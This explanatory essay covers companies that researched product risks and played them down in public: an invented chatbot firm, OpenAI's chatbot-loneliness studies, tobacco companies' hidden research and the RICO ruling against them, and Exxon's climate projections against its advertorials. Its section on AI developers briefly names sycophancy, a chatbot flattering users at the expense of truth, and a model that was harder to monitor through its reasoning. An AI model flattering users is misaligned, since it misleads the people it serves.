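# Companies That Researched Inconvenient Risks and Downplayed Them in Public

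## What does it mean for a company to study a risk and play it down?

Companies are often the first to have evidence that their products do harm, because they make the products, watch people use them, and have good reason to find problems before a regulator or a newspaper does. Some have found harm and kept quiet, or given the public a more reassuring account than their own staff's conclusions supported. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, because their own workers fell ill, but did not disclose it. Tobacco companies and the oil company Exxon are the best-known precedents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the companies that develop AI chatbots now face similar accusations.

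Other companies never did the research. To the public, they can look the same as companies that did it and kept the results private, since there is no study to read in either case. A company that did the research has an *internal finding*, which is a result about a product's risks that its own staff or contractors produced, whether or not it was ever made public. A company that didn't has an *unstudied risk*. The remedies also differ, because a law that forces companies to disclose their findings achieves nothing where no findings exist, and a law that forces them to do research achieves little against a company that has already done it and withheld the results.

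### Five patterns

Bellwick, an invented company, illustrates the differences. It runs a popular chatbot, and the question is whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

Suppose nobody at Bellwick has ever considered whether its chatbot affects users' loneliness. Staff check the chatbot for wrong answers and weapon-making instructions. If a journalist asks about loneliness, a spokesperson can truthfully say that Bellwick has no evidence of an effect. That reply is close to worthless, and it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that Bellwick checked.

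Now a psychologist on Bellwick's staff proposes to follow 2,000 users for six months, and her managers turn her down. This is a *declined study*. Bellwick still has no finding, and the managers may have had ordinary reasons, such as money, a product launch, or doubts about the design. But the company can no longer claim that the idea never occurred to anyone, and her proposal probably explains why she was worried.

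In another version, the managers approve the study but stop it after six weeks, when early surveys suggest that the heaviest users are getting lonelier. An *abandoned study* like this falls short of a finding, because a pattern in six weeks of answers might well have disappeared by the sixth month. It matters a lot why the managers stopped it. The early numbers may have played no part if Bellwick cut every research project that week, but coincidence is harder to believe if it cut only this one, two days after an executive saw the numbers.

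Alternatively, the psychologist finishes the study and concludes that heavy use does make people lonelier, but her report goes only to a dozen executives. Bellwick now has a *withheld finding*, a completed result that the company did not disclose to those it concerned, in this case its users and perhaps their parents and a regulator.

Finally, Bellwick may publish the full report on a site that researchers read, while its chief executive tells a television interviewer that there is no sign of the chatbot isolating anyone. The finding is public, and a reporter could look it up, but most of the chatbot's users will hear only the interview. This is *downplaying*, which means publicly making a risk seem smaller or less certain than the company's own findings indicated at the time.

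A company can also downplay a risk while keeping its findings secret, which makes the downplaying hard for outsiders to detect. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) recounts that in the 1960s the head of the Lead Industry Association told a subcommittee on pollution that lead posed no public health hazard in America. The association had earlier suppressed research that did not support that position.

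Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 publications on eight industries, from gambling to pharmaceuticals, and catalogued the ways companies influence science. Several of these match the patterns at Bellwick: preventing "risky" research, doing it covertly so that it can be hidden or abandoned, suppressing publication, and misrepresenting evidence. They found companies controlling or suppressing the publication of unwelcome results in all eight industries, but covert or prevented research in only four. They caution that a gap in their table means they found no evidence of a practice, which doesn't show that the industry refrained from it. The lower count may also partly reflect how few documents exist about studies that were never carried out. Because the catalogue lists only strategies, it doesn't cover companies that never thought of the question.

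### What the company found, who knew, and what it said

The accusation "Bellwick knew its chatbot made people lonely, and lied about it" contains three claims, about what the company found, who in the company knew, and what the company told outsiders. Each can be true while the others are false, and each may rest on a different kind of support. A court's finding that a company knew of a risk, or the company's own admission, is much stronger evidence than a plaintiff's allegation that no court has tested.

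A company's findings are seldom as clear as the psychologist's report. The nearest real counterpart is a pair of studies that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, carried out with the MIT Media Lab and released in spring 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to a type of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

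That is an unwelcome result for a chatbot company, but it does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative. On average, participants became slightly less lonely, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays or the season as the reason. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so we can learn little from the trial about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

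Other trials have had different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people spent 21 days either playing word games or talking to a companion chatbot, the kind people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness. So an OpenAI executive who read the company's own results in 2025 would have learned of a correlation worth following up. The company had some evidence, but it would be an overstatement to say that the executive "knew ChatGPT makes people lonely".

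Saying that "Bellwick" knew could mean that the chief executive knew, or that a single analyst did. The psychologist's report may have reached the safety team but not the press officer who wrote the reassuring statement. This is *suppression* if someone deliberately kept the report from the public, a regulator or the company's own decision-makers, and *organisational silence* if it wasn't passed on but nobody decided to hide it. Telling the two apart usually takes internal documents.

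As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, many technology companies' products routinely collect and analyse data about users, so staff may come across signs of harm without a dedicated study. Data that nobody has examined is not a finding, and it would be odd to call it knowledge. Still, a company that holds such data has less excuse for never having looked, because much of the expensive part of the research is already done.

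A company may describe the same result differently to different audiences. OpenAI and the Media Lab announced their two studies in a joint blog post, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The first finding it lists is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The result about time spent comes fifth, in a sentence that describes extended daily use as "associated with worse outcomes" and does not mention loneliness. The abstract of the trial paper names loneliness, dependence, problematic use and reduced socialising. The post's order and wording are more favourable to the company, but it does report the result, correctly describes it as a correlation, and links to both papers, so it is not downplaying by the definition above. A spokesperson who told reporters that the studies had found no link with heavy use would have been downplaying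 the result.

### Silence and hindsight

Companies leave most of their analysis unpublished, usually for innocent reasons. A study may be too weak to support a conclusion, contain personal data, or concern a fault that engineers fixed before anyone outside the company used the product. People have grounds to object when a company withholds information that someone needed, such as a user at risk or a regulator with a right to it. Withholding a result is part of downplaying a risk only if the company also says something that the result undercuts. Bellwick would not be downplaying the psychologist's finding if it withheld the report and said nothing about loneliness, though withholding it might still be disgraceful.

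Selective publishing is a borderline case. A company that publishes its good results and withholds the bad ones can mislead readers without writing anything false. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. They know of no published research by Facebook on measures that failed, and they think it more likely that the company had tried some than that it succeeded on its first attempt. That guess seems reasonable, but as they say, outsiders without internal records can hardly ever tell whether a company has withheld results.

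Whether a statement downplays a risk depends on what people in the company knew when they made it, and later research can make earlier caution look like deceit. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users. About half gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was still there two weeks after they were free to use the assistants again.

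Suppose a Bellwick spokesperson had said in 2025 that research on chatbots and loneliness was mixed. That was a fair description in 2025, and the new experiment does not turn it into a lie. Repeated in December 2026 without any mention of the experiment, the same sentence would be harder to defend. (Even now the answer to Bellwick's question is not a plain yes. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping was no greater for people who had spent more time with AI each day, though it was greater for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.)

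Later evidence that a product is safe does not excuse a company that played down worrying findings at the time. If Bellwick's executives read the psychologist's report in 2024 and told the public in 2025 that they had seen no cause for concern, they misled people, and would have done so even if every later study had found the chatbot harmless.

### How AI developers learn about risks, and where they report them

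AI developers look for problems with their systems in several ways. Before release, staff run *evaluations*, in which they give the model (the trained system underneath a chatbot) a set of prompts and score its replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test sets that draw on difficult conversations from real use. Because these conversations are difficult, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Developers also do *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a system behave harmfully. OpenAI does part of this with automated attackers that adjust their approach after each reply.

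After release, researchers can study usage logs. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had software label more than 3 million conversations for signs such as pet names or requests for support, without any person reading them. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional talk and that some of these users became more emotional over time, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else, such as a divorce. To learn more, researchers have to run surveys and trials that ask people how they are, and these are slow and expensive. Of the 2,539 people recruited for the four-week trial, 981 finished.

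Only user studies measure loneliness itself, and even a closely related evaluation can miss it. In October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to an earlier model's system card with a new test for "emotional reliance", which checks that the model does not write things that company policy forbids on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. That is worth checking, and an obvious target for similar tests is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. But 84% of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some said afterwards that without it they had taken their questions to friends and colleagues. If help with ordinary tasks displaces company, a grader could read every reply and find nothing to object to.

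Developers mostly report the results of pre-release tests in a *system card*, also called a model card, which also covers the model's risks and safeguards. These cards do contain bad news. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, and repeated this in the short public version, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its newest model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the chatbot's standing instructions had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, describes mixed results compared with the previous model on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing. The Astra card also has a dated log of changes, including a correction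 to its scores on a health test, so readers can check what OpenAI was reporting in a given week.

In the blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. It also estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and described such conversations as rare. Earlier that year, Phang and colleagues had put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 400 million, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

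## What did tobacco companies learn about smoking, and what did they say?

Researchers outside the tobacco companies discovered that smoking causes lung cancer. Doctors had been writing about the association since at least 1939, and in 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave many of them skin cancer. Newspapers covered the mouse results. On cancer, the companies mostly hid the fact that their own scientists agreed with the outside researchers. They also knew things about nicotine and "light" cigarettes that outsiders did not.

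### The "open question"

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to the public's alarm, and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would advertise its brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what", according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeal ruling in the US government's later case against the industry. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. In it they said that nobody had proved a link with lung cancer, that their products did no harm, and that more research was needed. They kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years.

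*The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, which lists the acts of fraud that the government charged, also describes the advertisement as a pledge to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and tell the public the results. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund the research, and it became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the public relations executive John W. Hill had persuaded the companies' heads that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt.

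In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote a report describing a large volume of material that "indicted" smoking as a health hazard. By his account, company lawyers said nobody should circulate it. A few years later another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, isolated benzopyrene, which causes cancer, from cigarette smoke. The company's president, Edward Darr, visited his laboratory and said he was "somewhat perturbed". Soon afterwards, Rodgman recalled, Darr said in a speech that Reynolds scientists had searched diligently for benzopyrene in cigarettes and could not find it. Both accounts come from a 104-page memo that Jones Day, the company's main outside law firm, wrote in 1985. A congressional committee published the memo in 1998, and the Los Angeles Times reported its contents in *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*.

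If Rodgman's account is right, the same man heard the result and then denied it, which is a clear case of downplaying. The account comes from only one employee, but the lawyers who wrote it down worked for Reynolds and had no obvious motive to make their client look worse.

The claim that nobody had proved the link is harder to judge. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1957 study group that included members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute. The group concluded that the evidence established "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the most common type of lung cancer among smokers. But Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in her trial ruling in the government's case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dated the scientific consensus only to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. So "not proven" was arguable in January 1954,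 but became harder to defend every year.

Kessler found that before 1964 the companies internally recognised the growing evidence, and that their joint campaign denied a link they acknowledged in their own documents. In December 1965 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations body, still called the matter an open question. It said in a press release that if something in tobacco caused cancer, the industry wanted to find out, "and the sooner the better".

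### Nicotine and light cigarettes

In 1994 someone anonymously sent Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of internal papers from Brown and Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT). Glantz and his colleagues analysed them in the medical journal JAMA in 1995 and concluded that the companies had recognised some thirty years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke could cause cancer.

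Tobacco companies did a great deal of research. According to PBS, the BAT companies met in Southampton, England, in 1962 and decided on a secret programme either to disprove the link with lung cancer or to isolate and remove the harmful components of smoke. They built a laboratory called Harrogate and planned to use 6,000 mice. Trying to make a safer cigarette was a decent aim, but it makes little sense for a company that believes ordinary cigarettes do no harm, as the industry was telling its customers. In 1963, Brown and Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

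Staff at Philip Morris reached similar conclusions. In 1974 one of its scientists told the company's president that calling smoking a habit was "simply not an adequate explanation." In the early 1980s two others, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can cause dependence. Philip Morris cancelled their research in 1984 and later said it had not disclosed the work because it was proprietary. DeNoble testified that when Food and Drug Administration investigators contacted him ten years later, he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement.

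In public, the industry played down nicotine addiction. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release compared smokers' "attachment" to cigarettes with people's attachment to tennis, candy and hamburgers. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. DeNoble testified before the same subcommittee two weeks later.

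The industry's research on light cigarettes is probably the clearest example of a withheld finding, because smokers had little chance of learning the facts elsewhere. People who switched to a low-tar brand tended to puff more often, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers until they got their usual nicotine, which also gave them more tar. A 1978 BAT memo recorded that most habitual smokers did this, which researchers call *compensation*. The trial evidence suggested that for some time the companies understood compensation better than regulators or public health scientists did, while promoting the brands as "health reassurance". William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that his colleagues and supervisors tried to restrict any public acknowledgement of compensation.

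### Closed laboratories, foreign laboratories and lawyers

The major American tobacco companies may also have agreed not to do biological research on their products in-house. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, wrote a memo urging the company to do such research so that it would have its own data to counter public health studies. SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, a wiki article on the memo, interprets part of it as an allusion to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" against this work. This is weak evidence compared with the rest of the tobacco record. If the agreement existed, Reynolds did not keep to it, because by 1967 it had staff studying emphysema in animals that inhaled cigarette smoke.

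Reynolds ended that work abruptly in March 1970, when it told 26 members of its biological research division, including the scientist Joseph Bumgarner, to hand their notebooks to the legal department and then fired them. The episode became known as the "mouse house massacre". Bumgarner testified in a later lawsuit that supervisors had praised the work and that he strongly suspected the company feared a subpoena. *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported a different explanation from a Reynolds lawyer. He said that most of the division's research served the company's non-tobacco business, and that the need for it had shrunk after Reynolds sold one subsidiary and dropped a planned acquisition. He added that the emphysema project had produced no major breakthrough.

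In *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, Bergman and Zill reproduce a confidential memo from December 1969 in which a Reynolds scientist mentions that rats exposed to smoke from up to 500 cigarettes had developed emphysema. That same year, another Reynolds scientist assured the legal department that certain reports could easily be removed from the research files if the defence of lawsuits required it, in a memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files* (1998). These documents make Bumgarner's suspicion more credible, but they don't rule out the business explanation, and both could be true. The reason for abandoning the emphysema study remains in dispute.

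Philip Morris moved much of its animal research to Europe. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* notes that the company bought a German laboratory known as INBIFO. In the 1980s, it routinely tested smoke on rodents there and at a centre in Belgium. One series of experiments compared "sidestream" smoke, which drifts off the burning tip and makes up most of what bystanders breathe, with the smoke that smokers inhale. Rats exposed to the smoke that smokers inhale had recovered by the next morning, while those exposed to sidestream smoke still made whistling and rattling sounds. According to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, a consultant discussed the findings in a letter to Philip Morris's chief scientist.

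*The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* reports that by 1997 Philip Morris was preparing to publish some results from INBIFO, a foreign laboratory, so using a laboratory abroad does not in itself prove concealment. The evidence of concealment is more direct for Reynolds. The Jones Day memo includes instances in which the company had research done in Germany and kept it there, out of reach of its opponents in the United States.

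Lawyers were involved in nearly all of this. According to the same memo, Reynolds generally did not allow in-house research on smoking and health, and lawyers rather than scientists chose the outside projects. One leading lawyer told scientists to write "alleged" whenever they mentioned carcinogens. In the mid-1970s a company scientist found a way to remove carbon monoxide from smoke, and the lawyers forbade him to publish it. He believed they feared that disclosure would force the company to adopt a safer but potentially very expensive process. Reynolds's general counsel replied in 1998 that hundreds of lawyers were suing the industry, and that its own lawyers should take an interest in exactly these issues.

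That is a fair reason for lawyers to read research reports, but a poor one for letting them decide what scientists may study. Kessler thought the practice extended across the industry. She wrote in her introduction, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". Their control also makes the surviving record harder to interpret. For example, when a Reynolds report refers to "alleged" carcinogens, we can infer little about how certain its author was.

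### What the court found

The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations in 1999 under RICO, a racketeering law. It had to show that they had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury, in a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits.

In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the health effects of smoking and secondhand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, their control of nicotine levels, light cigarettes, and their marketing to young people. She also found that they had suppressed research and documents to keep the public from learning the truth and to limit their liability in court. But she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to use or market feasible designs for less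 hazardous cigarettes. The appeal judges largely upheld her ruling in 2009, though they dismissed the trade organisations from the case and sent back parts of her order for reconsideration.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a company can only intend something through the people who work for it. The D.C. Circuit therefore looked at the state of mind of those who made, ordered or approved each statement. Sometimes there was direct evidence. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a televised interview that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies. Kessler found that this contradicted what Wakeham had told Cullman two years earlier. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute admitted in writing to the institute's president that the industry's basic position might expose it to a finding of "false or misleading statements".

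For most statements, the court had to infer intent. The appeal judges said it could do so if company research repeatedly pointed to a conclusion, internal memos repeatedly accepted it, and a senior executive then publicly denied it. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a particular memo reached the executive's desk. The inference was strong here because the knowledge was so widespread. Farone testified that he had never talked with a scientist at Philip Morris who said that smoking doesn't cause disease, and that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence without disputing it. The judges added that an executive who recklessly disregarded the truth would also have had the necessary intent.

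### The companies' defence

The companies argued that their statements on secondhand smoke were honest opinions on an unsettled question, since Kessler herself had found no scientific consensus before 1986. The judges replied that what outside scientists thought did not determine what the companies themselves knew. In 1980, for example, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on damage to nonsmokers' airways and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging". The judges' reply seems right to me in principle, but it needs evidence like this, because a company that merely sides with a shrinking minority of scientists may be sincere.

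The companies also claimed that the dispute over addiction was about wording, because scientists had changed the definition over the years. The definition had changed, but the industry's representatives had testified that nicotine did not cause "addiction or dependence", so a narrower definition of addiction did not excuse their testimony. They also argued that their denials could not have mattered, since the public already knew smoking was dangerous. The judges held that a false statement counts if its subject would matter to a reasonable buyer, whether or not the buyer believes it. This defence is also hard to reconcile with the companies' claim that they were giving their honest opinion, because it implies that no sensible person would have accepted that opinion.

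The companies also invoked free speech, but the judges answered that the First Amendment does not protect deliberate falsehoods, even those meant to influence the government. Kessler had already excluded six alleged acts that consisted of testimony to Congress, so the finding of fraud rested on other statements, such as press releases and advertisements.

The companies' best legal point was that some passages of Kessler's ruling relied on "collective intent", the idea that a company can intend fraud because its staff, taken together, knew that a statement was false. The appeal judges doubted that theory but upheld her ruling because she had also relied on what individual executives knew. Altria Group asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), whether a company could be liable without evidence that any particular individual intended to defraud. R.J. Reynolds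 (2010) complained that the ruling punished opinions on public policy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, leaving the ruling in place without deciding either question, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. In 2017 and 2018, the companies published the corrective statements that Kessler had ordered, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

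### Why the government could prove it

The government could compare a company's written findings with its public statements on the same point. Reynolds scientists, for instance, had written that the presence of carcinogens in cigarette smoke was "now well established". Twenty-eight years later, the company published an advertisement that called the connection between smoking and disease "an open controversy". Together, the two documents were evidence that the company had publicly disputed a risk its own scientists had reported, not just that it had been wrong or kept quiet.

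The companies could normally have kept their lawyers' memos confidential, but a Minnesota judge applied an exception for evidence of crime or fraud. The companies fought the ruling up to the Supreme Court and lost, which led to the release of 39,000 documents in April 1998, including the Jones Day memo. The two sides in the federal case exchanged millions more, and Kessler ordered the companies to give the public access to the documents they disclosed in litigation. Philip Morris and Reynolds later agreed to pay $6.25 million to support the largest online collection, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds Settle with Justice Department Over Tobacco-Industry Document*.

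Even this archive is incomplete. Rodgman, the chemist who found benzopyrene, wrote in a handwritten note that he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million for violating an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

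## What did Exxon's scientists project, and how did the company speak about it?

Exxon published a large part of its research on global warming in scientific journals and at least one US government report, unlike tobacco companies, which kept much of their research on smoking from the public. The main accusation against Exxon and ExxonMobil, the company it formed with Mobil in 1999, is that they told the public, through executives and advertisements, that the science was too uncertain to act on while their own scientists were contributing to it.

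### Exxon's research on carbon dioxide

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) describes one of his graphs. It came from an outside climate scientist and showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

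Exxon then began its own research. From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s it spent tens of thousands of dollars on joint work with Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty laboratory, and its scientists built climate models, usually with academic colleagues. Exxon staff wrote in a 1979 internal study that, according to the most widely held theory, the trend in fossil fuel use would "cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They added that the existing models were highly uncertain.

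In 1982 the company's research arm prepared a briefing, marked proprietary, that circulated widely among managers. Its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius. The briefing also said that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and that preventing the effect "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". Exxon's staff knew that outside scientists had reached similar findings. Two years later Henry Shaw, an Exxon scientist, showed colleagues a table that set the company's estimate beside those of leading research institutions, which ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees.

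The internal projections that have become public stop in 1985, but Exxon's scientists, and later ExxonMobil's, published papers on climate until at least 2014, almost all about research methods or ways to limit warming. One of the scientists, Haroon Kheshgi, contributed to the 1995 report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described a "discernible human influence on global climate". But Exxon's public affairs strategy, according to an internal memo from 1988, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

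### How good were the projections?

Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for any that gave both a forecast of temperature over time and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They found seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003, which together contained 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections and taken the other four from outside research.

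The researchers converted the graphs to numbers and compared each projection with measured temperatures from the year of the document until 2019 or the end of the forecast. They first fitted straight lines to the projected and measured temperatures and compared the slopes in degrees per decade. Even a projection based on a perfect understanding of the climate would fail this test if people burned much more or less fuel than the modeller had assumed.

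Their second test corrects for this. It uses *radiative forcing*, which is the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences impose on the planet, in watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is the warming a projection implies for a doubling. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the later level divided by the earlier one.

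The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the measurements by no more than the 95% margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed on temperature alone (63%), and 12 passed after the correction for forcing (75%). But several of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each set of projections once, 10 of 12 passed on temperature (83%) and 9 of 12 after the correction (75%). The headline result, that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, is the range of these four counts.

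On average the company's documents projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 degrees per decade. The average for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 was 0.19 ± 0.03. (Two projections appear in both groups, but leaving them out makes almost no difference.)

Supran and colleagues also calculated *skill scores*, because a forecast with wide error margins can pass the accuracy test without being very useful. A skill score compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. For temperature, the 16 projections had an average score of 67%. The company's own models averaged 72%, and the independent ones 69%. The graph in the 1982 briefing narrowly failed the accuracy test but had a skill score of 82%. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too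 much warming.

These scores are impressive, but nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known them, so what the company's scientists believed at the time is more relevant to the accusation. The study found that the uncertainty in their projections was about 21% either way, close to the 16% in the independent ones, and that this range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, company scientists also estimated when such warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

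Executives described the science very differently. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that we lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His company's scientists had published projections in 1997 and would publish more in 2003. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because the models "simply are not that good". The 1982 graph implied a difference of 1.3 degrees, but a 33-year-old graph from a simple model is weak evidence of what Tillerson himself believed. Raymond's statement is harder to excuse because his company's published projections were only three years old.

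### Journals and newspapers

A few quotations could be unrepresentative. Supran and Oreskes (2017) tried to address this in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* by classifying 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil. The documents included 36 *advertorials*, paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, which ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

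One of the two researchers classified every document, marking passages that accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans, and then giving the document an overall position. A paper could count as accepting this implicitly, for example by assuming that greenhouse gas emissions cause warming. To check the results, both researchers independently classified 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

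They also allowed for reasonable doubt. They did not fault documents from 1990 or earlier for questioning whether warming was happening, or documents from 1995 or earlier for questioning whether humans were causing it. The IPCC first reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995, respectively. The results were as follows.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
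|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" and said the role of human emissions was still unknown. Another, from 2000, used a graph of sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. The scientist Lloyd Keigwin, whose data it showed, called this "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

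The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of the 18 documents (17%) simply accept human-caused warming, 11 mix acceptance with doubt, and 4 express only doubt. The allowance seems fair, since almost all of these documents date from before 1990, when doubt was respectable. But the mix of views means the popular story that Exxon was certain in private and doubtful in public is too simple. Supran and Oreskes describe the advertorials as reflecting only the doubtful side of a mixed internal discussion.

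The comparison with the peer-reviewed papers is stronger because it does not depend on old memos and the two kinds of document overlap in time. In 2004, for instance, ExxonMobil scientists published a paper about carbon dioxide disposal as a way to limit climate change. That year, ExxonMobil said in an advertorial that scientific uncertainties limited "our ability to make objective, quantitative determinations regarding the human role" in recent climate change.

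Here Exxon downplayed a finding that had been published. Supran and Oreskes estimate that the scientific articles probably had average readerships of tens to hundreds, while the newspapers potentially reached millions. At least for the later years, a journalist could have found the discrepancy without a leak or a subpoena, but would have had to know that the papers existed and be able to understand them. The fact that a company published its research therefore doesn't show that it was candid about it.

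Twenty-four of the documents mention that limits on warming could leave fossil fuel reserves unusable, but none of the advertorials do. The company had not kept the idea secret, since 17 of the 24 documents were publications of some kind. Leaving an idea out of an advertisement is also less serious than contradicting it.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil has said it "unequivocally" rejects allegations that it suppressed climate research. It points to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and accuses its critics of quoting selectively. The list is a good answer to the claim that Exxon hid its climate science, but not to the charge that the company contradicted that science. Supran and Oreskes had written in their study that suppression was not the question. In a reply to the company, *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they called its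 defence a straw man.

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, published a more detailed criticism in the journal that had carried the 2017 study. *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (InsideClimate News) summarises his objections. He argued that the study blamed Exxon for advertorials that Mobil had published before the merger, and compared them with Exxon's internal documents. He also said that the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and that the campaign group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" that sample.

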